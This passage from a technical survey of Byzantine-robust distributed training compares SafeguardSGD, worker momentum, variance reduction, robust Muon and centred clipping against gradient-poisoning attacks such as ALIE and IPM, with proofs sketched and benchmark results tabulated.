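The surrogate median may belong to a Byzantine worker, but more than half of the workers have sums within θ of it, and at least one of them must be honest. If θ is large enough that any two honest sums lie within θ of each other, every honest sum is within 2θ of the surrogate, and the server never removes an honest worker. Honest sums spread apart in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so the thresholds are of order √T₀ and √T₁. The server does O(nd) extra work per round, much less than Krum, which compares every pair of vectors.

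The theorem assumes that the loss is smooth and, as before, that no honest gradient is further than V from the true one. Let Δ be the excess loss at the start and q the largest gradient that the operator will accept. Leaving out logarithmic factors, and choosing units in which V and the limits on smoothness equal 1, the number of rounds required is of the order of

(δ² + 1/n) · dΔ/q⁴

With high probability, a constant fraction of the models visited by then are approximate local minima. At these points, the gradient has norm at most q, and the loss curves downwards by at most √q in any direction. The operator can make q as small as desired by training longer.

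The second condition rules out saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some direction. Meeting it requires the long window and the added noise, because a model can take many rounds to leave a saddle point. If the operator only wants a small gradient, one window is enough, no noise is needed, and the factor d disappears.

### Why staying below the threshold limits the harm

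Because the server uses the average gradient, a worker's sum equals its contribution to the model's movement during the window, apart from the learning rate. If the Byzantine workers stay just below the threshold, their combined errors over T rounds total at most on the order of δV√T, whereas a steady bias at full strength would reach δVT. Over 10,000 rounds, the threshold reduces the possible total to about a hundredth of that, ignoring logarithmic factors.

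SafeguardSGD has no equivalent of Pᵢ, so errors that cancel in the sum but oppose the current gradient in each round might seem to be a danger. Allen-Zhu and colleagues proved that they are not. If the gradient were the same throughout a window, only the sum of the errors would matter. The gradient does change as the model moves, but part of that movement comes from the errors themselves. For a loss with curvature 1, the effect of this part depends on

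Σₜ ⟨e₁ + … + eₜ₋₁, eₜ⟩ = ½ · ( ‖e₁ + … + e_T‖² − Σₜ ‖eₜ‖² )

where eₜ is the total error in round t. The threshold limits the first term on the right, and the bound on individual gradients limits the second. The rest of the movement comes from the true gradients, and the proof limits its effect by keeping the window to about 1/γ rounds.

The resulting bound on the average squared gradient is of the order of

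Δ/(γT) + γ(δ² + 1/n)

for the version with one window and no added noise. With a per-round filter, a steady bias of b adds b² to this average whatever the learning rate. Here the attacker's term contains γ, so a lower learning rate and a longer run can make it as small as the operator likes.

### Tests with four Byzantine workers out of ten

Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Each run made 140 passes through the data, or about 70,000 rounds. The short window covered one pass and the long window covered six. They compared their method with the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median, Krum and Zeno, which tests each gradient on a small batch of the server's own data. Training on the honest workers alone gave 91.7 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 68.0 percent on CIFAR-100.

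| Attack | SafeguardSGD, CIFAR-10 | Earlier defences, CIFAR-10 | SafeguardSGD, CIFAR-100 | Earlier defences, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIE, z = 0.3 | 91.8% | 21–33% | 68.0% | 5–11% |
| Sign flipping | 92.1% | 22–71% | 68.1% | 2–28% |
| Wrong labels | 92.4% | 32–92% | 68.8% | 5–68% |
| Gradients 1,000 rounds old | 91.4% | 29–79% | 66.4% | 4–45% |
| Gradient times −0.6 | 89.3% | 12–74% | 60.0% | 1–5% |
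| Gradient times −0.7 | 92.1% | 15–33% | 64.9% | 1–3% |

SafeguardSGD removed all four ALIE workers within 150 rounds. By round 100, the gradient sums of any two honest workers were 5.3 to 6.3 apart, while those of an honest and a Byzantine worker were at least 12.5 apart. ALIE was equally unsuccessful in a test where 24 of the 50 workers were Byzantine and z was about 1.5.

Some of SafeguardSGD's advantage comes from averaging many gradients, where rules such as Krum keep only one. In the tests with wrong labels and with old gradients, it detected no attackers and so averaged all ten gradients, which worked well enough. Plain averaging also reached 81.4 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under sign flipping, more than any of the earlier defences. Averaging does not explain SafeguardSGD's result under ALIE, where it removed every attacker almost at once.

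Allen-Zhu and colleagues designed the last two attacks in the table, both versions of IPM, against SafeguardSGD. They found that a factor of −0.6 never got a worker removed, while −0.7 sometimes did. When four of the ten workers send −0.6 times the gradient, the average is (6 − 2.4)/10 = 0.36 of its normal size, so training still goes in the right direction but more slowly and with relatively more noise. This attack lowered accuracy by 2.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 8 points on CIFAR-100.

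The stronger factor did less damage because the server caught some of the attackers, removing one, two and four of them in three runs on CIFAR-10. The second window helped catch them. On CIFAR-100, SafeguardSGD with two windows caught two attackers in every run and reached 64.9 percent accuracy, while a version with a single three-pass window caught one attacker in three runs and reached 59.8 percent.

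### Huge gradients, thresholds and permanent removal

SafeguardSGD removes a worker only after using its latest gradient. Karimireddy and colleagues exploited this delay by having four of ten workers send random vectors with a standard deviation of 10⁸. The server applied these vectors once before removing the workers, and the model could not recover, whether the attack came in round 1 or round 2,000.

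ByzantineSGD's third check would prevent this, because it compares the latest gradients and excludes outliers before the model moves. Allen-Zhu and colleagues mention in a footnote that a server can add the same check to SafeguardSGD. Their theorem in effect assumes the check is in place, since it requires Byzantine gradients to be within V of the true one too. The flaw is easy to fix, but an operator who implemented the published algorithm without the footnote's check would be exposed to one of the crudest attacks.

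Karimireddy and colleagues also objected that SafeguardSGD used different thresholds for different attacks, although a real attacker can change its method after the operator has set the thresholds. This was a fair criticism of the first version, in which Allen-Zhu and colleagues set the thresholds with a trial run of 20 passes. The later version calculates them in every round. With ten workers, the server finds how far from each worker's sum it must go to include the five nearest other sums. It chooses the worker for which this distance, s, is smallest, and removes any worker whose sum is at least 1.5 · max(s, 5) from the chosen worker's sum.

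The main text of the later version still requires a trial run on an honest worker, but according to a footnote this is no longer necessary. The same constants worked for every attack in the table. But the 5 is based on the length of this network's gradients at the start of training, so a different model would probably need a different value.

A third objection, from Karimireddy and colleagues, is that assuming a strict limit on every honest gradient excludes even normally distributed noise. Allen-Zhu and colleagues reply in a footnote that their results also hold, up to logarithmic factors, if large deviations are sufficiently rare. This condition covers the normal distribution but not the heavy-tailed noise that Karimireddy and colleagues consider common in deep learning. With such noise, a few extreme gradients could push an honest worker's sum over the threshold.

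Under permanent removal, the server would then lose that worker and its data for the rest of training. Allen-Zhu and colleagues therefore tested a version that readmits all workers at the end of each long window. The theory still holds because it requires only that the same workers remain honest within a window. This version can use a machine again after it fails and recovers. It also tolerates honest and Byzantine workers swapping identities every six passes, and it maintained good accuracy under ALIE.

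Each reset also gives the attackers another chance. If the server again took 150 rounds to catch them, they would be active for 5 percent of each 3,000-round window. ALIE would do little damage in that time, but without the check on the latest gradient, an attacker could send another huge vector after every reset. Karimireddy and colleagues add that the method becomes sensitive to the window length.

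### A weak attacker in a fire-detection system

Running sums are most useful against attacks too weak for a per-round filter to detect. Argyrou, Bahroun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Fire Detection with a Rotating Coordinator*, using a network that recognises fires in indoor camera images. They divided the training images evenly among five workers, one of them Byzantine throughout, and adapted SafeguardSGD to windows of 10 and 30 rounds.

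In their "stealth-flip" attack, the Byzantine worker multiplies its gradient by 1 − α. For α below 1, this shortens the gradient without changing its direction, although they describe it as a partial inversion. The next table gives the difference between the false and correct gradients as a multiple of the correct one, and the size of a plain average of all five gradients.

| Attack | Difference from the correct gradient | Size of the average | Mean round of removal |
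|---|---|---|---|
| Sign flipping | 2.0 | 60% | 3.0 |
| Gradient times −0.1 | 1.1 | 78% | 6.3 |
| Stealth-flip, α = 0.8 | 0.8 | 84% | 10 |
| Stealth-flip, α = 0.5 | 0.5 | 90% | 16.7 |
| Stealth-flip, α = 0.3 | 0.3 | 94% | 28 |
| Stealth-flip, α = 0.2 or less | 0.2 or less | 96% or more | Never |

In every row with a removal, the difference times the round of removal is between 6 and 8.4, as expected if the deviation grows steadily until it reaches a fixed threshold. At that rate, an attacker with α = 0.2 would reach the threshold after about 40 rounds, longer than the long window. Argyrou and colleagues attribute the missed detections to drift that looks like honest variation. A longer window would catch weaker attackers, but the server would take longer to respond.

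Krum cannot permanently remove a worker. When α was between 0.4 and 0.5, it selected the attacker's gradient in about 35 percent of rounds, compared with 20 percent for a random choice. Shortening a gradient also shrinks its noise, which brings it closer to the others. The lack of noise in ALIE's vector helps it pass in a similar way.

The effect on the finished model was small, however. Argyrou and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on images with and without fire. At α = 0.5, balanced accuracy was 95.5 percent with SafeguardSGD and 95.4 percent with Krum. When the attacker sent −0.1 times its gradient, Krum did slightly better, at 95.9 percent compared with 95.5 percent for SafeguardSGD. At α = 0.2 or less, the undetected attacker changed the accuracy by no more than 0.1 points. The experiment is therefore better evidence that SafeguardSGD detects attackers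 than that it protects the model, since one worker in five that sends a shortened gradient can do little harm anyway.

Plain averaging among honest workers reached 98.4 percent in the same study. Neither robust method got above 96.1 percent even without an attack, and the study does not explain the gap.

Argyrou and colleagues stored the sums without a permanent server by making a different worker the coordinator in each round. The outgoing coordinator passed on the sums and the list of removed workers. Detection was just as fast as with a fixed server. But a Byzantine worker can become coordinator before it is removed, and this happened once in the tests with −0.1 times the gradient. That worker briefly controlled the aggregation, though the model's accuracy did not suffer. They did not test several attackers acting together or an attacker that adapts to the defence.

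### Predictions, reputations and other records

FLDetector instead predicts a worker's next update from its earlier ones and an estimate of the curvature of the loss. According to *FedRecover* (2022), the server flags a worker whose updates do not match the predictions in several rounds. In the version that *FedSECA* (2024) used for comparison, a worker's score is its average prediction error over ten rounds. If the scores form more than one cluster, the server divides the workers into two groups and uses only the group with the lower scores.

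This test detects inconsistency, unlike a running sum, which detects a consistent bias. ALIE's vectors contain little random noise and shift in nearly the same direction every round, so they could be easier to predict than honest gradients computed on small batches. FLDetector's ability to catch them should therefore depend on how noisy the honest updates are.

*Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need* (2022) addresses the risk of removing honest workers. Its method, MUD-HoG, uses each worker's past gradients to distinguish attackers from honest workers with poor-quality data. It is also meant to distinguish attackers who want to ruin the model from those who want it to make specific mistakes.

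Several systems from 2025 and 2026 use a worker's history to compute a reputation score, which determines the worker's influence. *FLARE* (2025) lets only workers with a high enough reputation take part in a round, and its tests include ALIE and an attack that adds a small drift to honest gradients. In *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026), a method with long-term reputations reached 67.3 percent accuracy under ALIE with a fifth of the workers Byzantine, compared with 58.4 percent for Krum. Krum is a weak baseline here because ALIE is known to defeat it.

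A worker's reputation can recover, which makes mistakes less harmful but also helps attackers who behave well from time to time. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation* (2026) tested a reputation score with 90 percent of its weight on the past. A fifth of the workers began reversing their gradients in round 10, and by round 30 their scores had fallen from 1.0 to below 0.3, while honest workers stayed above 0.85. Some attackers regained part of their reputation by sending honest updates around rounds 40 to 50. If each honest round counts as 1, a worker with a score of 0.3 needs only about 15 honest rounds to get back to 0.85. Attackers cannot recover this way under SafeguardSGD without resets.

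A record is also unreliable if workers can falsify the information in it. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) tracks the training loss that each worker reports and gives less weight to workers whose losses change abnormally. In its experiment, the attacker manipulated the reported loss, which produced obvious spikes. A Byzantine worker could instead report a plausible loss and send a false gradient. Karimireddy and colleagues had already noted that many reputation schemes depend on workers reporting correct statistics.

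*SENTINEL* (2026) keeps a running average for each stage of the model rather than a record for each worker. It deals with pipeline-parallel training, in which each worker computes one stage and passes its results on, and it compares those results with the stage's average. Its theorem limits how large an undetected disturbance can be, but a steady disturbance below that limit could continue indefinitely.

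An attacker may also try to corrupt the history. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) presents FedMAST, a backdoor detector that adds only accepted, low-risk updates to its rolling history. When a round looks suspicious, the server switches from plain averaging to a robust rule and keeps that round's updates out of the history. FedMAST does not require workers' real identities, but each worker must keep the same pseudonym.

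## Momentum computed by the workers, 2020 to 2026

SafeguardSGD requires a server that recognises every worker and stores two sums for each of them. The workers can keep the history themselves instead. With worker momentum, worker i sends a running average of its own gradients in place of the latest one:

mᵢ(t) = β · mᵢ(t − 1) + (1 − β) · gᵢ(t)

Here gᵢ(t) is the gradient worker i computes in round t, and β is the weight on past gradients. The server passes the n averages through an ordinary per-round filter and uses the result to update the model. It stores nothing about individual workers and removes none of them.

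The algorithm retains information about past gradients in the workers' averages, even though the filter has no memory. Shuffling the gradients among the workers would change those averages, so the algorithm is not permutation-invariant and Karimireddy and colleagues' lower bound does not apply to it.

### Averaging before the filter

Momentum on the server uses the same formula, but it averages the filter's output over rounds rather than its input. If the server takes a plain average, worker and server momentum give the same model, because the order of averaging over workers and rounds doesn't matter. With other rules the order matters, because averaging over rounds doesn't remove a steady bias in the filter's output.

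The first of the two problems behind the lower bound illustrates this. Each of 300 honest workers sends a value 5.5 below the usual one in about one round out of 30, and the optimum is at 0.18. These rare values don't affect the median, so the model settles at zero when the server computes the momentum. If each worker averages its own gradients with β = 0.99, the rare values lower its average by about 0.18, give or take 0.07. The median of the 300 averages is then about 0.177 below the usual value, so the model settles within 0.01 of the optimum.

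In the second problem, 60 of the workers are Byzantine and the honest workers have no noise. The honest workers' averages are all equal, so the median is right whatever the Byzantine workers send, and the same filter now handles both problems.

### How much the noise shrinks

The noise in a worker's average is a weighted sum of the noise in its past gradients, with weights of 1 − β, (1 − β)β, (1 − β)β² and so on. Noise from different rounds is independent, so the variances add up:

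variance = (1 − β)² · (1 + β² + β⁴ + …) · σ² = (1 − β)/(1 + β) · σ²

As with momentum on the server, a steady gradient or a steady bias passes through at full strength. An attacker who goes on shifting by one standard deviation of the gradients therefore stands out far more:

| β | Standard deviation of the momentum | A shift of 1σ, in these units | Batch size with the same effect | Average age of the gradients |
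|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | σ | 1 | 1 times | 0 rounds |
| 0.9 | 0.23σ | 4.4 | 19 times | 9 rounds |
| 0.99 | 0.07σ | 14 | 199 times | 99 rounds |

Momentum with β = 0.99 reduces noise as much as using a batch 199 times as large, but each worker still computes one ordinary gradient per round and the model receives just as many updates.

In an example with 51 workers, 10 of them Byzantine, Krum selects a false vector shifted by 1σ in every coordinate when the workers send gradients, because its score is about 60σ² and an honest vector's is about 78σ². When honest workers send momentum with β = 0.9, their scores fall to about 4σ². The false vector's score falls only to 32σ², so Krum rejects it.

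The attacker can adapt by having each Byzantine worker keep a correct momentum, then recomputing ALIE with the mean and spread estimated from these vectors instead of from gradients. The permitted number of standard deviations, z, does not change, because it depends only on n and f. At z = 1, the false vector's score falls to about 3σ², and Krum selects it again. But the bias in the update is 0.23σ instead of σ, or 0.07σ with β = 0.99. For a quadratic loss, the excess loss where the model settles is proportional to the square of the bias, so it falls by a factor of 19, or 199 with β = 0.99.

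With a fixed β, momentum lowers the error floor but does not remove it. The remaining bias still adds up from round to round, and Özfatura and colleagues found that its direction becomes steadier. The floor disappears only if β moves closer to 1 as training gets longer.

IPM sends a negative multiple of the honest average, a vector whose length does not depend on the spread. Momentum makes this vector harder to hide. In the rough calculation for Krum with 14 honest and 11 Byzantine workers, an attack with ε = 0.1 succeeded when the honest average was shorter than 3σ. With momentum, this limit falls to about 0.7σ for β = 0.9 and 0.2σ for β = 0.99. The attack can still reverse the model's steps near a minimum, but only once the gradient is much smaller than it had to be without momentum.

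### The ratio of noise to gradient

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, who had also designed Bulyan, were the first to propose worker momentum against ALIE and IPM, in *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-Resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021). They traced the failure of the existing defences to the variance-norm ratio, the variance of the honest vectors divided by the squared length of the true gradient. When this ratio is too high, Krum's theorem, for instance, no longer guarantees a useful direction.

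They describe their method as one that increases the variance but reduces the ratio. The variance increases because momentum in its usual form omits the factor 1 − β and simply adds up discounted gradients:

mᵢ(t) = β · mᵢ(t − 1) + gᵢ(t)

With β = 0.9 and a steady gradient, the expected vector becomes ten times as long, so its squared length grows 100-fold. The variance grows only 5.3-fold, so the ratio of variance to squared length falls by a factor of 19, as with the other form. In the earlier example with seven workers, the Krum theorem allowed an error of 2.2 around a true gradient of 1. With β = 0.9 it would allow only 0.5, so the guarantee would apply.

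This calculation assumes that the true gradient keeps its direction. If the model swings from side to side across a narrow valley, successive gradients partly cancel in the average, and the ratio may improve much less or get worse.

El Mhamdi and colleagues tested 736 training configurations that combined the two attacks with six defences. They ran each configuration five times and recorded the model's highest accuracy. Where an attack had lowered this accuracy by at least 20 percent, worker momentum always raised it again, and in more than 60 percent of these cases it recovered at least 20 percent.

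This evidence is much broader than that in most papers on the subject, which test only a handful of settings. It also shows that momentum was only a partial remedy, since recovery was below 20 percent in up to four of every ten damaging cases.

The first version of this work, from February 2020, proves that worker momentum reduces the variance-norm ratio, although Karimireddy and colleagues write that the work came without theoretical guarantees. A lower ratio does not imply that training converges, which Karimireddy and colleagues proved in December of that year.

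### What the filter has to guarantee

Their theorem applies to any filter that meets a definition. Suppose that at least (1 − δ)n of the vectors x₁, …, xₙ are honest and independent, and that the expected squared distance between any two honest vectors is at most ρ². Let x̄ be the honest average and x̂ the filter's output. The filter is a (δ_max, c)-robust aggregator if, for every Byzantine fraction δ up to δ_max,

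E‖x̂ − x̄‖² ≤ c · δ · ρ²

where c is a constant. The filter must give this result without knowing which vectors are honest. Karimireddy and colleagues adapt a known result from robust statistics to show that every filter has an error of at least the order of δρ² in some cases, so the definition asks for the best possible dependence on δ.

The definition requires the filter to return the exact average when δ is zero. Krum fails this requirement because it returns a single worker's vector, and the median fails it too. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that their own rule, centred clipping, meets the definition with δ_max = 0.1 and c = 4,000. Because c is so large, the result shows how the error scales but does not give a usable estimate of its size.

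Worker momentum lowers the bound on the filter's squared error by reducing ρ². For gradients with independent noise, ρ² is 2σ², so the squared error can be as large as 2cδσ² in every round. For momentum with β close to 1, ρ² is only about (1 − β)σ².

### Why the error now tends to zero

A β close to 1 also has a drawback. The older gradients in the average come from earlier versions of the model, so the average lags behind the current gradient. The theorem balances noise against lag by tying β to the learning rate γ:

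1 − β = 8Lγ

where L is the upper limit on the curvature. The average reaches back about 1/(1 − β) rounds. In that time the model moves by about γ/(1 − β) times the length of the gradient, which changes the gradient by at most L times as much. With this choice of β, the change is about an eighth of the gradient's length, however small γ is.

With Δ for the excess loss at the start, and leaving out constant factors and the effect of the noisy first rounds, the proof arrives at

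average of ‖∇f(xₜ)‖² over T rounds ≤ Δ/(γT) + γLσ² · (1/n + cδ)

As in SafeguardSGD's bound, γ multiplies everything that the attacker contributes. The reason here is that a smaller γ allows a β closer to 1, which leaves less honest noise to hide in. Choosing γ in proportion to 1/√T makes both terms shrink at the same speed, and the average squared gradient is then of the order of

σ · √((1/n + δ)/T)

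This tends to zero as training gets longer, for any δ that the filter tolerates. A larger Byzantine fraction requires a lower learning rate and a β closer to 1. (One remark in the paper prints a formula in which both change the other way, but the theorem and the surrounding text are clear.)

The attack still slows training. With 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, 1/n + δ is 0.24 instead of 0.04, so if c were 1 the model would need about six times as many rounds to reach the same accuracy. Going from 25 workers to 1,000 would reduce the number of rounds by a factor of 40 without attackers, but only by about a sixth if a fifth of the workers are Byzantine.

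SafeguardSGD's bound contains δ² where the momentum bound contains δ. With five Byzantine workers out of 25, these are 0.04 and 0.2. SafeguardSGD gets this better dependence by assuming that the noise in every honest gradient never exceeds a limit V. Since V can be much larger than σ, an operator cannot tell from the two bounds which method will train faster. The momentum theorem also guarantees only a small gradient, so it does not rule out saddle points.

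### Five filters on CIFAR-10

Karimireddy and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, batches of 32 images and 100 passes through the data. They tested five filters (the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median, the trimmed mean, Krum and centred clipping) with β = 0, 0.9 and 0.99. The attacks were ALIE, IPM with ε = 0.1, reversed gradients and wrong labels.

Momentum generally sped up training and improved the final model, most of all under ALIE and IPM, and β = 0.99 gave steadier training curves than β = 0.9. Centred clipping did best in almost every test, and under ALIE and IPM its results were very close to those of a run without attackers.

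The paper is inconsistent about how many workers were Byzantine. The main text gives 11 for IPM and five for the other attacks, while the appendix gives 11 for all attacks. Two details support the appendix. The z of about 1.06 that the appendix reports for ALIE fits 11 Byzantine workers, whereas five would give 0.25. The comparison run without attackers had 14 workers, which is the number of honest workers left when 11 of 25 are Byzantine. If the appendix is right, momentum withstood a much stronger version of ALIE than the main text suggests.

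Either number puts the tests outside the theory, since Karimireddy and colleagues proved their result about centred clipping only for Byzantine fractions up to 10 percent. They also kept β fixed in the tests instead of moving it closer to 1 for longer runs. The tests support the practical claim that momentum helps, although β = 0.9 was not enough in Yang and colleagues' runs with small batches and three Byzantine workers out of eight. The tests by Karimireddy and colleagues do not show whether the error tends to zero. Their results are plotted as curves, each from at least two runs.

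### Extending the guarantee to older filters

The theorem did not cover the median or Krum, although momentum had improved both in the tests. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues covered both in 2022 with RESAM, the framework introduced in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums*. They objected that earlier proofs relied on assumptions that real training often violates, and that varied too much between papers for anyone to compare the results. RESAM assumes little more than a smooth loss and bounded variance in the noise of the honest workers' gradients.

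Their condition on the filter F is looser. For any group S of n − f vectors with average v̄_S, the output must satisfy

‖F(v₁, …, vₙ) − v̄_S‖ ≤ λ · (the largest distance between two vectors in S)

for some fixed number λ. The honest workers form one such group, so the condition limits the filter's error to λ times the honest spread. Unlike cδ, λ does not have to vanish when there are no attackers. This lets in the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and a slightly modified Krum.

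Convergence does not require a stricter condition. For any λ, the permitted error is a multiple of the spread among honest workers, and worker momentum can make that spread arbitrarily small. The choice of filter therefore affects how long training takes, but not whether the error tends to zero.

A large λ still keeps training from getting the full benefit of having many workers, even though momentum reduces the noise in the single vector that Krum selects. The largest distance is also a pessimistic measure, because a single noisy worker can determine it. Bareilles and colleagues' robustness coefficient avoids this by using the variance of all the honest vectors.

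### Variance reduction

Lag limits how close β can be to 1 in ordinary momentum. Variance reduction removes most of the lag. In the version that Karimireddy and colleagues analyse, momentum-based variance reduction, each worker computes two gradients on the same batch, one at the current parameters xₜ and one at the previous parameters xₜ₋₁. It then sends

dᵢ(t) = gᵢ(xₜ) + β · (dᵢ(t − 1) − gᵢ(xₜ₋₁))

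Equivalently, the worker mixes the latest gradient into its old average with the usual weight of 1 − β, then adds β times the change between the two gradients. Both gradients come from the same examples, so most of the noise in their difference cancels, leaving a good estimate of how the true gradient has changed since the last round. The expected value of the average is therefore the current gradient instead of a mixture of past ones.

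With the lag gone, 1 − β can be of the order of L²γ² instead of Lγ, which leaves Byzantine workers far less noise to hide in. If a robust aggregator combines the vectors, the average squared gradient is of the order of

(Lσ · √(δ + 1/n)/T)^(2/3)

apart from constants and the starting loss. After a million rounds, T^(−2/3) is a tenth of the T^(−1/2) that ordinary momentum achieves. The attack also costs less. With 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, the number of rounds increases about two and a half times instead of six, if c is again set to 1. Without attackers, the speed matches a known lower limit for this kind of problem.

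This method doubles the number of gradients to compute. It also assumes that the gradient on each batch, not just the gradient over all the data, changes smoothly as the model moves. Karimireddy and colleagues' experiments use ordinary momentum, so they don't test how well the faster method resists ALIE or IPM.

Gorbunov, Horváth and colleagues proposed a different method, Byz-VR-MARINA, in 2023. In a few randomly chosen rounds, every honest worker computes the gradient over all its data. In the other rounds, it uses a small batch to estimate only how its gradient has changed since the previous round. If all workers hold the same data, their full gradients are identical, so an attacker has no spread to imitate. The occasional full pass is practical for a worker with a modest dataset, but not for one that trains on an endless stream of new examples.

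Workers can also compress what they send to save bandwidth, but compression adds its own errors. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026) addresses this with Byz-DM21, in which each worker takes a running average of its gradients and then a running average of that average. Byz-DM21 combines this double momentum with error feedback, which later corrects for what compression left out.

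If both averages use β = 0.9, the second halves the variance left by the first but doubles the average age of the gradients to 18 rounds. A single average with the same age would have almost the same variance (0.027σ² compared with 0.026σ²), so double momentum gives almost no extra protection against a hidden shift. Its advantage is a smoother signal, which is easier to compress.

### Muon and relaxed smoothness

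In all of these methods, the step length depends on the filtered vector. Two analyses from 2026 cover methods that fix the step length in advance, so a false vector can affect only the step's direction.

Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues study a server that filters the workers' momentum and divides the result by its own length, as Yang and colleagues had done. Earlier proofs assume one limit L on the curvature everywhere. Bolatov and colleagues use a weaker condition, called (L₀, L₁)-smoothness, under which the curvature may be as high as

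L₀ + L₁ · ‖∇f(x)‖

so the loss can bend more sharply where the gradient is large. An ordinary step would be longest in exactly those places and could overshoot, and a step of fixed length avoids this.

*Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) keeps the usual limit on curvature but changes how the server measures length. Muon, an optimiser from 2024 that has worked well for language models, treats the momentum of each layer as a matrix. The singular values of a matrix are the amounts by which it stretches space along different directions. Muon sets them all to one, so that the step is equally strong in every direction. In the Byzantine-robust version, workers send ordinary momentum, the server filters it, and only the filtered result has its singular values set to one.

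With γ now standing for the fixed size of the step, their bound on the average gradient is of the order of

Δ/(γT) + Lγ · (1/2 + 2β/(1 − β)) + C · σ · √((1 − β)/(1 + β))

if all workers have similar data, and leaving out the effect of the noisy first rounds. C depends on the number of workers, the filter and the size of the weight matrices. The last term contains the same noise factor as before. The middle term measures the lag, and it grows quickly as β approaches 1. If T increases and the operator adjusts γ and β to match, all three terms tend to zero.

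Experiments on the trade-off trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 500 rounds with 25 workers, five of them Byzantine. The filter was the geometric median, applied after averaging the workers' vectors in pairs. The attacker adapted the direction of its false vectors to the training.

| β | Noise, relative to one gradient | Lag factor in the bound | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 73.4% |
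| 0.7 | 0.42 | 5.2 | 82.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 18.5 | 74.0% |
| 0.97 | 0.12 | 65.2 | 51.0% |

The best result came from a β well below the usual 0.9, and β = 0.97 was far worse than no momentum. This is partly because the run was short. In Karimireddy and colleagues' tests, where β = 0.99 worked well, ResNet-20 trained for thousands of rounds. The workers also had very different data, and averaging over time does not reduce lasting differences between them. Finally, Muon moves the model by the same amount in every round, so old gradients go out of date quickly.

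Malinovsky and colleagues compared Muon with simpler updates under ALIE and IPM, using the same filter and β = 0.9. After Muon, the most accurate was an update that keeps only the sign of each coordinate. With ResNet-18, its accuracy fell from 54.3 percent without an attack to 43.3 percent under ALIE and 47.2 percent under IPM. With ViT-Tiny, a small transformer for images, its accuracy fell by less than a percentage point under ALIE and by about six points under IPM. Muon had higher accuracy in all these tests. When they increased the number of Byzantine workers to eight, Muon still reached 69.1 percent under IPM with ResNet-18, and 90.1 percent when the workers' data were much more alike.

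Most of Muon's advantage is unrelated to attacks. Without an attacker, it reached 88.0 percent accuracy with ResNet-18, over 30 points more than the sign update in the same number of rounds. Malinovsky and colleagues therefore ran a fairer comparison, training the same already trained model for 200 more rounds with either Muon or a method that only fixed the length of each layer's update. An IPM-type attack did only 1.9 points less harm to Muon than to the other method.

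These tests are also weak evidence about the filter, because under the milder attacks a plain average of the workers' momentum did at least as well as the geometric median. The geometric median did better when the attacker could query the filter, try four candidate vectors and send the most harmful one. Its accuracy still fell from 88.1 to 36.5 percent, compared with a fall from 88.7 to 10.0 percent under the average.

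### What worker momentum costs

A running average responds slowly to a sudden change in the true gradient. It takes 22 rounds to make 90 percent of the adjustment with β = 0.9, and 229 rounds with β = 0.99. With β = 0.99, the weighted mean age of the gradients in the average is 99 rounds, which was roughly one pass through a worker's data in Karimireddy and colleagues' tests.

A high β also limits the speed of training. For a quadratic loss, each round at best multiplies the distance to the optimum by √β in the long run, whatever the learning rate. Getting ten times closer takes at least 44 rounds with β = 0.9 and 458 with β = 0.99. This matters in a run of 500 rounds but hardly in one of 10,000.

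Momentum adds little computation. Each worker stores one more vector the size of the model and updates it once per round, and the server does no more work than its filter already requires. Variance reduction takes more computation because it requires a second gradient.

Unlike SafeguardSGD, worker momentum does not remove any workers. Byzantine workers can send a false vector in every round until training ends, and the operator has to rely on the honest workers' vectors staying close together. But the server never excludes an honest worker by mistake, and behaving well for a while does not let an attacker deviate further later.

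Nearly all of this evidence comes from small models. ResNet-20 has about 270,000 parameters, and the ResNet-18 in Malinovsky and colleagues' tests has 11 million. Their largest model was a language model with 38 million parameters, and commercial language models are thousands of times larger. They trained it on simple children's stories with seven honest and two Byzantine workers. Under the strongest attack, its perplexity per byte, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose from 1.875 to 1.938 with Muon and from 2.268 to 2.358 with AdamW, a widely used optimiser. The test did not include ALIE or the weak, hidden form of IPM.

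## Centred clipping (2020) and the attack redesigned against it (2022)

Worker momentum still needs a filter on the server, and Karimireddy and colleagues designed one to go with it. Centred clipping discards no vectors, but limits how far each one can pull the result. The server uses the previous round's aggregate as a centre and measures how far each worker's vector lies from it. It shortens any difference longer than a radius τ to exactly τ, averages the differences and adds the result to the centre:

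aₜ = aₜ₋₁ + (1/n) · Σᵢ (mᵢ − aₜ₋₁) · min(1, τ/‖mᵢ − aₜ₋₁‖)

Here aₜ is the aggregate in round t and mᵢ is the momentum that worker i sends. In the following example, the centre is (1, 0), τ is 1 and one of five workers is Byzantine:

| Worker | Vector sent | Difference from the centre | Length | Difference after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (1.3, −0.4) | (0.3, −0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, −0.4) |
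| Honest | (1.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Honest | (0.4, 0) | (−0.6, 0) | 0.6 | (−0.6, 0) |
| Honest | (2.2, −1.6) | (1.2, −1.6) | 2 | (0.6, −0.8) |
| Byzantine | (−29, 40) | (−30, 40) | 50 | (−0.6, 0.8) |

The clipped differences average (0.06, 0.08), so the new aggregate is (1.06, 0.08). A plain average would have given (−4.7, 7.76). The Byzantine vector can move the aggregate by at most τ/n, or 0.2, however far away it lies. The honest average is (1.375, −0.3), and part of the aggregate's error comes from clipping the fourth honest vector.

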